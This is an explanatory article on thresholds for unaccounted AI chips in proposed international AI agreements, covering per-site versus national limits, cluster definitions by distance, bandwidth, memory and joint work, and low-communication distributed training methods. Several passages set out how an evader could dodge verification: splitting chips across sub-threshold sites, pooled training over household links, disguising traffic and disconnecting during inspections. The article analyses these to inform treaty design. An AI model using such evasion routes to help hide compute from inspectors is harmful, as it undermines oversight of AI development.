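# Per-Site and National Limits on Unaccounted AI Chips

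## What a limit on unaccounted AI chips is, and the two ways to count

A limit on unaccounted AI chips sets how much AI computing hardware may be missing from the records before inspectors treat the gap as a problem. It would be part of an international agreement under which states restrict the training of very large AI models and check on one another by tracking the chips needed for that training. No such agreement is in force, though there are drafts and research proposals. Officials already count chips for other reasons under national export rules.

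An AI chip is a processor built or well suited for training and running large AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. No sharp line separates these chips from other advanced processors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does not require one. It includes hardware designed for other purposes if it can be used for AI, and the combined capacity of a set of chips determines whether the set falls under the agreement.

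### Why agreements would count chips

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. The work is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Scher and colleagues use the size of a run as a stand-in for what the model will be able to do, because nobody can confidently predict that before the model exists. They would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

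A foreign inspector cannot directly observe the FLOP used in training. Chips are easier to track because they are expensive physical objects, frontier training takes thousands of them, and few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory, but chips that companies have already sold are harder to track.

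Several proposals rest on this reasoning:

- Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China, whose members would bring every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored facilities.
- Andrea Miotti and colleagues, in *A Narrow Path* (2025), would license large training runs and large clusters and ban still larger ones. Their licensing line for clusters, 10^17 FLOP per second, is about 100 H100s.
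- Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) has the same structure with a line ten times higher, at about 1,000 H100s.
- Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), would ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP.
- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would begin with a unique ID for each state-of-the-art chip and a registry to track it.
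- Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, catalogue ways of checking compliance. For universities and small startups they suggest tax incentives to move their few chips into large data centers.

### The units

Chips differ a great deal in speed, so a bare count of them means little. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, an amount of computing capacity equal to that of one Nvidia H100. US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. In the form that Scher and colleagues give,

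TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. The factor of 2 is there because each step is a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of 15,824. Because of the bit length, a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score.

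Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by a research organisation that estimates the world's computing stock, equates 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips with 126 H100-equivalents. One A100 is therefore 0.315 of an H100-equivalent, which corresponds to a TPP of roughly 5,000. A TPP figure can also be converted into H100-equivalents. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, allows case-by-case licences for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, or about 1.3 H100-equivalents per chip, provided they also stay under a limit on memory bandwidth.

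A single H100 has a TPP of 15,824, which can be mistaken for the combined speed of sixteen H100s, 15,824 trillion operations per second. The numbers match because each H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second, which is multiplied by 16 bits to get the TPP and by 16 chips to get the combined speed.

Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed. Epoch AI compares 8-bit speeds where a chip supports them, and so rates Google's TPUv7 at about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The two methods can rate the same chip differently, so negotiators would have to choose one to give a limit of 16 H100-equivalents a fixed meaning.

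### Why some chips will always be missing

A chip is undeclared if its owner should have reported it and did not. It is unaccounted if production or sales records show that it exists but nobody can show where it is. Hidden chips can be both. But an undeclared cluster is not unaccounted if intelligence officers know where it is, and an unaccounted chip may be in a scrapyard rather than hidden.

The gap in today's public records is large. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They call these "chips", but the numbers are probably H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3% of the world stock, which implies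 a stock of about 22 million. Locations are less well known than owners. In its survey of large data centers, Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of the total.

Part of any gap has an innocent explanation. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and Epoch AI notes that weeks or months can pass between delivery and a working installation. Owners also throw out broken chips. Scher and colleagues propose that states treat every broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction, because discarded and hidden chips are both missing from the count.

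Chips can also go unaccounted for because they are diverted. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's own check of the company's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of these went to China. Its median estimate for all smuggling to China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been discovered; Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80%. The research group C4ADS (2026) reviewed six months of government records and judged that its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume of diverted chips.

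With records like these, a rule that allowed no missing chips would put many countries in breach on the day it took effect.

### Registration, exemption and tolerance

Discussions of "the threshold" tend to run together three numbers that do different work.

A registration threshold is the size above which the owner or the state must report a cluster. Scher and colleagues set it at 16 H100-equivalents. Each state would hand over a register of all larger clusters within 120 days of the agreement's start, then update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips.

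An exemption is the size below which an owner has no duties. In a simple agreement, this might be the same as the registration threshold, but in the MIRI draft, owners below that threshold still have duties. A university with ten H100s would not have to register them, but it could not link them with other chips to form a larger cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for banned training. Governments would also make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent. The effect of an exemption also depends on whether it applies to clusters or to owners. A company with ten unconnected clusters of 15 chips would have nothing to register under a 16-chip threshold for clusters, but a rule for owners would count all 150 chips together.

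A tolerance is the number of missing chips that inspectors accept before raising an alarm. The number missing is the difference between the records and the inspectors' own count. Suppose the records list 100,000 H100-equivalents in a country and inspectors can find 97,000. They would accept the gap of 3,000 under a tolerance of 5,000 but investigate it under a tolerance of 2,000. Nuclear inspectors have a reference quantity of this kind for bomb material. Nobody seems to have proposed one for AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in eight proposals, and every threshold concerns the size of a training run or the speed of a cluster.

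A chip in an exempt cluster is lawful and cannot count as undeclared, but it is unaccounted if nobody has recorded where it is. A generous exemption therefore uses up part of any tolerance for unaccounted chips even if nobody cheats, unless inspectors subtract an estimate of what small owners hold.

### Site by site, or across the state

A per-site threshold applies to each facility or cluster separately, while a national tolerance applies to all unaccounted or undeclared chips in one country combined.

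Under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents per site, a state could hold 15 at each of 1,000 sites, and inspectors could visit every site and find no breach. The state would still have 15,000 H100-equivalents outside monitoring, three times what a national limit of 5,000 would allow.

What those chips could do depends on whether they can work together. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers and running at half their peak speed, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the banned 10^24. A single 15-chip site would need slightly more than two years to reach 10^24. All 15,000 chips would need about 19 hours if they could work together without any loss. Distance and slow connections do waste some capacity, even with training methods that let separated groups of chips exchange data rarely. But the run would still finish in about eight days if nine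 tenths of the capacity were wasted.

A state can also break the site limit while staying within the national one. For example, a single hidden cluster of 2,000 H100-equivalents, with nothing else missing, is 125 times the site limit but well under a national limit of 5,000.

The case for site limits is largely practical. An inspector can walk into a building and count the chips without trusting import statistics. Small owners are unaffected, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own that many. The limit also partly reflects what inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues think data centers of 100,000 chips are easy to locate and those of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. They admit that 16 is already a challenge, and they chose not to go lower partly because lower limits are less feasible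 to enforce.

They also address the 1,000 sites through legal rules. Their draft counts chips networked to perform work together as one cluster wherever they are, and it forbids owners from breaking up a cluster to escape registration. But if the sites belong to unrelated universities, nobody has broken up a cluster. The breach begins only when the chips start working together, and an inspector counting chips one building at a time will not see that. Scher and colleagues do not expect many loose chips to remain once states have registered the larger clusters. They may be right, but they give no estimate of the number.

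The case for a national limit is that the danger depends on the total number of unaccounted chips in a country. Scher and colleagues say as much when explaining why states must track down old chips as well as new ones: "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips". In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research institute, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) likewise hold that verifiers must rule out large, decentralized collections of chips as well as hidden data centers. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent research, training spread over clusters too small to trigger monitoring could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold. The argument depends on pooling, the use of chips at many sites for one task. If pooling works badly, the 1,000 sites are effectively separate small laboratories, and a national limit would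 penalise a country for having many universities.

Measurement is the larger difficulty. Fifteen thousand H100-equivalents are less than 0.1% of the world stock, and the range in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate alone spans 1.3 million. With records this imprecise, a tolerance low enough to catch the 1,000 sites would cause false alarms in honest states, and raising it enough to avoid them could let through many times 15,000.

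Governments have kept national counts of chips they knew about. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a now-defunct rule from January 2025, capped sales to most countries other than close US allies. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the cap as the equivalent of 50,000 advanced processors per country for buyers without special authorisation, or up to 100,000 where the government had signed an agreement with Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2026 rule also uses a national total, limiting an exporter's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. In both cases officials add up sales that exporters report. To count missing chips, they would also need someone to go and find out how many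 are actually in the country.

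## What counts as one site: distance, network speed, memory and common use

Suppose a university has ten H100s in its physics building and ten more in a laboratory across the street. Under a limit of 16 per site, it has either two exempt sites or one site of 20 that it must register. A per-site limit therefore also needs a rule for when two groups of chips count as one site. Negotiators could base that rule on distance, the speed of the network between the groups, whether the groups work on the same task, or who owns them. They must also decide whether to measure a site's size by chip speed alone or by memory as well.

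### The definition in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues use the term "covered chip cluster" for a set of chips that must be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips belong to one cluster if they meet any of three conditions:

- they are physically co-located;
- the bandwidth between them, added up over separate machines, exceeds 25 Gbit/s (billion bits per second);
- they are "networked to perform workloads together".

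The draft requires the cluster to be registered if its combined speed exceeds that of 16 H100s, or if its accelerator memory exceeds the 1,280 GB that 16 H100s carry. Accelerator memory is the memory attached to the AI chips, not the server's ordinary memory. The speed limit is 16 × 989 = 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 253,184.

The draft's examples of covered clusters include three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, a pod of 32 Google TPUv6e chips, and every supercomputer. Two eight-chip H100 servers total exactly 16 H100-equivalents and are not covered. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, rates a single eight-chip server of Nvidia's later B200 generation at about 18 H100-equivalents, so a laboratory that replaced two H100 servers with one B200 server would have to register.

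### Why the line is at 16

The first of MIRI's reasons is training time, the week and the two years mentioned earlier. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so at half its peak speed it still completes about 989 trillion operations per second. Sixteen of them complete 1.58 × 10^16, and

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

Reaching the banned 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or 730 days. Scher and colleagues consider this "somewhat impractical" for an evader and think that whatever 16 chips can train in a realistic time probably poses little risk.

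Two years may be more practical under the agreement than it is now. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. Anyone who trains for longer than T will lose to a rival who starts later with better equipment. At present rates T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow the three rates to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, and T then rises to about 740 days, just enough for a single 16-chip site to reach 10^24. The better the agreement works at slowing research, the more patient an evader can afford to be.

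MIRI's other reasons are that few individuals own that many chips and that smaller sites are harder to find. Parshall estimates that a site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kW including cooling, as much as 20 American households, but about one in six US commercial buildings uses that much on average. Scher and colleagues call 16 a best guess and mention 8 as a possible replacement. Under their draft, the head of the technical body could change the number immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it.

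Other thresholds are much higher. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, required companies to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed rule to carry out the order, kept that figure. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, a date given in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The figures below for Miotti and colleagues and for Aguirre come from Koopmanschap and Barten's list.

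| Text | Register, report or license above | Ban above | First line in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB | no ban by cluster size | 16 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP per second | 10^19 FLOP per second | about 100 |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP per second | 10^20 FLOP per second | about 1,000 |
| Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposed rule | 10^20 operations per second | no ban | about 100,000 |

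The last column assumes 16-bit numbers. The executive order did not specify a bit length, and with 8-bit numbers about 50,000 H100s would have reached its threshold. A cluster of 900 H100s would need monitoring under the MIRI draft and a licence under Miotti's proposal, but it would fall below Aguirre's threshold and far below the executive order's.

### The same building

Distance is the easiest test to apply, since an inspector needs only a floor plan. The US Export Administration Regulations define a supercomputer partly by the space it fills. The system must be capable of at least 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. (A petaflop is 10^15 FLOP per second.) Racks 6.5 feet high covering 6,400 square feet of floor would fill that space. Officials use the definition to control exports for use in supercomputers in China.

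A limit on volume is in effect a limit on density, so an owner can avoid it by spreading the machines out. If a system were split into two halves of 60 petaflops each, at opposite ends of a long hall, the halves would not fit within the volume together, and neither would qualify by itself. The main drawback would be longer cables. The definition also uses speed with 64-bit and 32-bit numbers, whereas AI training mostly uses shorter ones, so a chip can be fast at training and still score poorly.

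Executive Order 14110 used a building, rather than a volume, as its unit. Its reporting duty applied to machines that were "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and connected by a fast network. Because both conditions had to hold, a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two data centers would have been below the reporting threshold at both, by the 16-bit count, even if it ran them as one machine. Companies have ordinary reasons to build this way. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how they could place smaller data centers wherever the grid has spare capacity and coordinate them as a single cluster.

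The 2024 proposal no longer required machines to be in the same building to count as one cluster. They counted if they were "transitively connected" over links faster than 300 Gbit/s, according to the wording quoted in *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*, by the law firm Steptoe. "Transitively" means that two machines count together even if they are connected only through a chain of other machines with fast links. With a fast enough connection, the company's two data centers would have counted as one cluster of 120,000.

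The MIRI draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, even if they are otherwise unrelated. If three customers of a commercial data center each rent space for one eight-chip H100 server, the building holds 24 chips and meets the definition. The draft does not say how close "co-located" is. Its example of three servers refers to a building, but a hospital or university may have dozens of buildings on one plot. Electricity records would not reliably show what counts as one site either. Parshall notes that some commercial buildings have a meter for each tenant while some large campuses have one meter for everything, and estimates about 1.17 customer accounts per site at the loads in question, with a range from 1 to 2.

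### Network speed

In conventional training, every chip needs the others' results after each small batch of data, so the chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data. A fast link between two groups of chips is therefore good evidence that they can work as one. The three texts set the speed at 100, 300 and 25 Gbit/s. Rahman gives 300 for both the executive order and the proposed rule, but the order's figure was "over 100 Gbit/s", and Mayer Brown (2024), another law firm, notes that the proposed rule raised it. Rahman says connections of 400 Gbit/s or more are standard in modern data centers, so a normal AI cluster would exceed all three thresholds.

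MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center. This protects people at home, but it also lets an evader use an ordinary internet connection and stay far below the limit. Newer methods let groups of chips train one model over slow links, and Rahman's main scenarios assume 100 Mbit/s, which is 1/250 of the limit. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports a system that trained a model with 107 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) over 1 Gbit/s. Parshall concludes that the 25 Gbit/s limit does little to hinder an evader except at the smallest sites.

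The draft defines bandwidth as the sum between separate machines, but it also does not specify which links to add up. If the sum included every internet connection in a network, 251 sites with 100 Mbit/s each would exceed 25 Gbit/s, and a large pool would count as one cluster. The same reading would group thousands of strangers' computers together, because almost every computer on the internet can reach almost every other. Scher and colleagues' explanation compares the figure with a non-data-center connection, which suggests they meant single sites.

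Parshall notes that nobody can enforce a limit on networking when the chips are sold, because the buyer can add equipment later. An inspector can read the rated speed of a server's ports, but very fast ports may have only a slow cable plugged in, and someone can replace the cable after the visit.

Network speed may be more useful for restricting known chips than for deciding which chips to register. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a very slow link out of it. The outside link would carry enough data for a chatbot's answers but too little for the updates that training requires. Inspectors would need physical access to install and check these limits, so this works only at sites already under monitoring.

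### Memory

Until April 2026 the MIRI draft measured clusters by speed alone. The limit of 1,280 GB came with *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a post by MIRI's Technical Governance Team. The rest of the definition stayed the same. (The post has 15,840 and 253,440 for the speed and TPP of 16 H100s because it rounds one H100 up to 990.)

The memory of a site's chips limits the size of the model it can help train, because in pooled training each site usually trains its own complete copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others at intervals. Training needs much more memory than the parameters alone take up, and Rahman's figures imply roughly 14 to 17 bytes per parameter. A site with 1,280 GB can hold a model of about 91 billion parameters.

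Under the old definition, an evader could get much more memory without registering by choosing chips with a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty 80 GB Nvidia A100s are together slightly slower than 16 H100s, so an evader did not have to register them. They have 4,000 GB of memory in total, enough for about 240 billion parameters.

A larger model makes better use of a large training run. The computation in a run is approximately

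C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the fragments of text from which the model learns. For the best result, N and D should grow together. Rahman's figures imply about 25 tokens per parameter, and for 91 billion parameters this gives 6 × 25 × (9.1 × 10^10)², or about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. An evader who wants a bigger run has to feed more text into the same small model, and the returns diminish. Rahman estimates that a model of this size trained with 10^25 FLOP would be only as good as a well-proportioned one trained with about half as much.

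The memory limit sharply reduces the permitted size of some sites but does not affect others. The table applies both limits to the hardware specifications that Rahman lists.

| Chip | Most chips under the speed limit | Their memory (GB) | Most chips under both limits | Speed then, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 1,280 | 16 | 16.0 |
| Nvidia GH200 | 16 | 2,304 | 8 | 8.0 |
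| Nvidia A100 80GB | 50 | 4,000 | 16 | 5.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 49 | 3,136 | 20 | 6.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 26 | 3,328 | 10 | 6.1 |
| Google TPU v5p | 34 | 3,230 | 13 | 6.0 |
| Google TPU v6e | 17 | 544 | 17 | 15.8 |

An owner of Huawei chips would thus have to register at well under half the computing speed that an owner of H100s could have without registering. In an agreement led by the United States and China, Chinese negotiators would probably notice this disparity.

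The two MIRI sources give different estimates of how much the amendment would raise an evader's costs. According to the post, it "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware. Rahman's paper, published a month later, puts the increase at roughly 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. In both, the evader would need about five times as many sites. The paper's figure is easier to interpret because it applies to a training run of a stated size. The number of sites may matter more than the added cost, because each additional site needs equipment, premises and technicians, any of which could expose the operation.

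The amendment does not affect the smallest violations. The cheapest way Rahman finds to exceed 10^24 FLOP uses two sites with 16 H100s each and costs about $1.6 million, and both sites comply with the memory limit. Large runs can also avoid the limit by splitting the model itself between sites, so that no site has to hold all of it. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* describes methods for doing this. In Rahman's cheapest plan for a run of 10^26 FLOP, pairs of 16-H100 sites share a model of 180 billion parameters. The sites have to send each other intermediate results over the internet in compressed form, which loses some accuracy.

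Parshall suggests that a determined state might also tamper with its AI chips by soldering on memory taken from other devices. An inspector could then no longer tell from the model number how much memory a chip has. The draft sets no limit on a server's ordinary memory, which is slower but could partly substitute for the memory on the chips.

The draft's wording also needs attention because it refers to "accelerator memory", which could include the graphics cards in film studios' rendering farms. The post and the paper describe a limit on high-bandwidth memory, the expensive kind used in data center chips, and Rahman says that rendering farms would be unaffected because their cards use another kind.

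### Work done together

The draft's third condition, joint work, applies at any distance and any network speed, so it covers sites that the other conditions miss. The 1,000 sites in the earlier example become a single unregistered cluster as soon as they train one model together. As written, the MIRI rule already adds up small sites whenever they cooperate, as a national limit would, and leaves out only those that work alone.

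The MIRI post accepts that pooled training "was already forbidden" before the amendment. However, violations are hard to prove. If inspectors discover one site of 15 chips, its owner can say that it is an ordinary small laboratory, which would be legal, and nothing about the hardware shows otherwise. The site would be part of a cluster if it exchanged data with other sites, but the inspectors may not know that those sites exist.

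Monitoring network traffic is unlikely to provide the proof. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so an observer sees only how much data moves and where it goes. Rahman calculates that a site could contribute to a run above 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 Mbit/s of traffic, below the average upload speed of an American household connection. The operators could disguise this traffic by varying its timing, adding misleading traffic, or routing everything through intermediate servers. Google DeepMind (2026) describes training across separate "islands" of chips in which a failure at one does not interrupt the rest, so a site could disconnect when inspectors arrived and the run would continue.

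Physical evidence is more promising. An inspector with access to the machines may find addresses of other sites, or parts of a model too large for the site to have trained alone. Rahman thinks evidence from a single site could expose the whole operation, and recommends that inspectors visit suspected sites at the same time. A technician who has serviced forty small installations for the same client could also report the operation.

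Inspectors could avoid the problem by requiring every small owner to keep records of what its chips have done and to show that it was not working with anyone else. But this would subject small sites to the monitoring that the threshold was supposed to spare them.

Read literally, the condition also covers harmless cooperation, because the draft refers to "workloads" in general rather than to training specifically. A company that answers chatbot requests from ten chips in each of 30 cities, and sends each request to whichever city is least busy, arguably has one cluster of 300 chips. Several universities that share their machines for weather forecasting might also have a single cluster. Negotiators could restrict the condition to training, but an inspector would then have to establish both that the sites were connected and what they were computing.

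### One owner

None of these texts combines sites just because they belong to the same company. Under the executive order, anyone who possessed large clusters had to report the computing power of each, but a company with many clusters below the reporting threshold did not have to report any of them. Counting all of an owner's chips together would close that gap, and officials would not need evidence about networks. The university in the opening example would have one holding of 20 chips, which officials could establish from its purchase records.

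This test works best against large companies. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* argues that so few firms own most of the chips that a government could track their purchases even if they spread the hardware over many data centers. It also says that cloud companies know which customers use a lot of computing power across their facilities. A customer could divide its work among several cloud companies, so the article suggests that these companies share information to detect this.

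That remedy shows why ownership is an uncertain basis for the count. The cloud company owns the chips, but its customer decides what they do, so a rule about owners would attribute the training run to the wrong party. An evader could also buy chips in small lots through separate companies. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn of "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. They distinguish training distributed over several clusters from decentralised training, in which members of a community contribute their own machines. In the decentralised case, the machines may have no common owner.

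A government that wanted to evade the agreement would have even more ways to divide its chips. It could leave them with ministries, state companies and public universities, each legally separate and below the limit. To apply an ownership test, inspectors would have to decide which of these bodies the government can direct, and in some countries those bodies would hold nearly every chip.

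## How chips at separate sites can train one model

Whether a thousand exempt sites can train a model together depends on how much data they must exchange. Conventional training exchanges far too much for an ordinary internet connection. Since 2023, researchers have developed methods that exchange a hundredth as much or less, and volunteers and small companies have used them to train models over the internet. The largest of these models has 72 billion parameters. How much computing power these methods would waste across hundreds of sites is uncertain.

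### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The simplest way to divide training among groups of chips is to give each group a full copy of the model and its own share of the text. At every step, each group calculates how much to change each parameter to improve the model's predictions. This list of corrections, called the gradient, has one number per parameter, so it is as large as the model. The groups average their gradients, apply the same correction to every copy, and only then start the next step.

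*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. At 32 bits per number, the gradient of a model that size takes up 288 GB. The usual averaging procedure would send about twice that, or 4,608 Gbit, over each site's connection. The chips at each site took about 40 seconds to compute one step, so the exchange has to be quick by comparison.

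| Connection | Speed | Time to exchange one gradient | Share of time left for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a modern data center | 400 Gbit/s | 12 seconds | 78% |
| Limit in the MIRI draft | 25 Gbit/s | 3 minutes | 18% |
| Good line between distant data centers | 5 Gbit/s | 15 minutes | 4% |
| Typical household upload | 60 Mbit/s | 21 hours | 0.05% |

The last column assumes the chips are idle during the exchange. In a data center, engineers avoid most idle time by sending some results while the chips compute others. This does not help when the exchange takes 2,000 times as long as the computation. Training Covenant-72B took roughly 165,000 steps, and the exchanges alone would have taken about 400 years over household connections. Epoch AI did a similar calculation for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and got 5,000 years.

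Conventional training also requires every machine to finish each step before any can go on. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which broke down 419 times in 54 days even though one company controlled all the chips. Machines connected over the internet drop out more often, and their messages take tens or hundreds of milliseconds to arrive, compared with a few millionths of a second in a data center.

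### Exchanging results less often

The basic remedy is to let each site train alone for a while before it compares notes with the others. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, applied this idea to language models. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". One round goes as follows:

1. All M sites start from the same parameters, θ_old.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for H steps without contacting the others. Site m ends with parameters θ_m.
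3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones: Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m. The result is the pseudo-gradient.
4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. A second optimization procedure, the outer optimizer, uses the average to update the shared model: θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ). Every site receives θ_new and the next round begins.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.80. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15. The simplest outer optimizer subtracts this average from the starting value and gets 0.85, the same result as averaging the sites' parameters. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which adds part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a parameter that keeps moving in the same direction moves faster. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues,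 2026) reports that Nesterov momentum gives much better models than plain averaging.

The pseudo-gradient is as large as an ordinary gradient, but the sites exchange it only once every H steps. With eight sites, Douillard, Feng and colleagues matched conventional training while communicating 500 times less. At that rate the exchanges in the example above would take ten months instead of 400 years. That is still too slow, but a connection a few times faster than a household line would be practical.

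### Sending less and waiting less

DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data sent, but each exchange still involves the whole model, and the chips wait for it to finish. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divided the model into fragments of a few layers and exchanged one fragment at a time. For a 108-layer model split into fragments of three layers, each exchange carries a thirty-sixth of the parameters. They also let the chips keep training while the data travelled, mixing in the result a few steps late, and compressed the exchanged numbers from 32 bits each to 4.

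In their simulations, a connection of 1 to 5 Gbit/s was enough for chips training models of 1 to 100 billion parameters to spend 95% of their time computing. Conventional training needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s. Larger models do not need proportionally faster connections, because the computing time per step grows along with the amount of data to send. However, the real training experiments used only two copies of the model, and the largest model had 4 billion parameters.

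The three changes also seem to depend on each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested late mixing without the fragments on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This gained almost nothing at low connection speeds, and training broke down within about 900 steps.

SparseLoCo, the method used for Covenant-72B, goes further with compression. It divides the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers, and a site sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block shrinks from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896, which is 146 times less. The site keeps a running record, e, of whatever it has not sent, and adds it to the next round:

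sent = Q(Top-k(0.95 × e + Δ))

e_new = 0.95 × e + Δ − sent

Here Top-k picks the 64 largest numbers and Q rounds them to 2 bits. A small change that keeps recurring builds up in e until it is large enough to send.

Decoupled DiLoCo, Google DeepMind's method for training on separate islands of chips, lets sites train without waiting for each other. Each site sends fragments of its model to a central program, the syncer, which averages whatever has arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text, and sends the result back. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, or one failure every 26 seconds across all the chips. With eight separate groups, the chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training that could continue on the surviving chips and 27% for conventional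 training that could not.

The model can perform worse if the syncer doesn't wait for other groups of chips to report. In a test that mixed two generations of Google's TPUs, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 when the syncer went ahead as soon as one group had reported. Giving the others a short grace period brought the score back to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

Google has also used the method outside simulations. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than with conventional exchanges.

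### What has been trained over the internet

Google's regions are large data centers under one owner, and so are the sites in Epoch AI's illustration of a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen locations. Each would exceed any per-site limit. The runs that matter for small exemptions are those where independent participants each contribute a few machines.

Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs, and nobody appears to have published a larger one since March 2026. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join. Up to 20 sites contributed to each round, with an average of 16.9, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. The run trained a model with 72 billion parameters (N) on about 1.1 trillion tokens (D). The formula C = 6 × N × D gives 6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12), or about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is almost half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the MIRI draft would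 ban training altogether.

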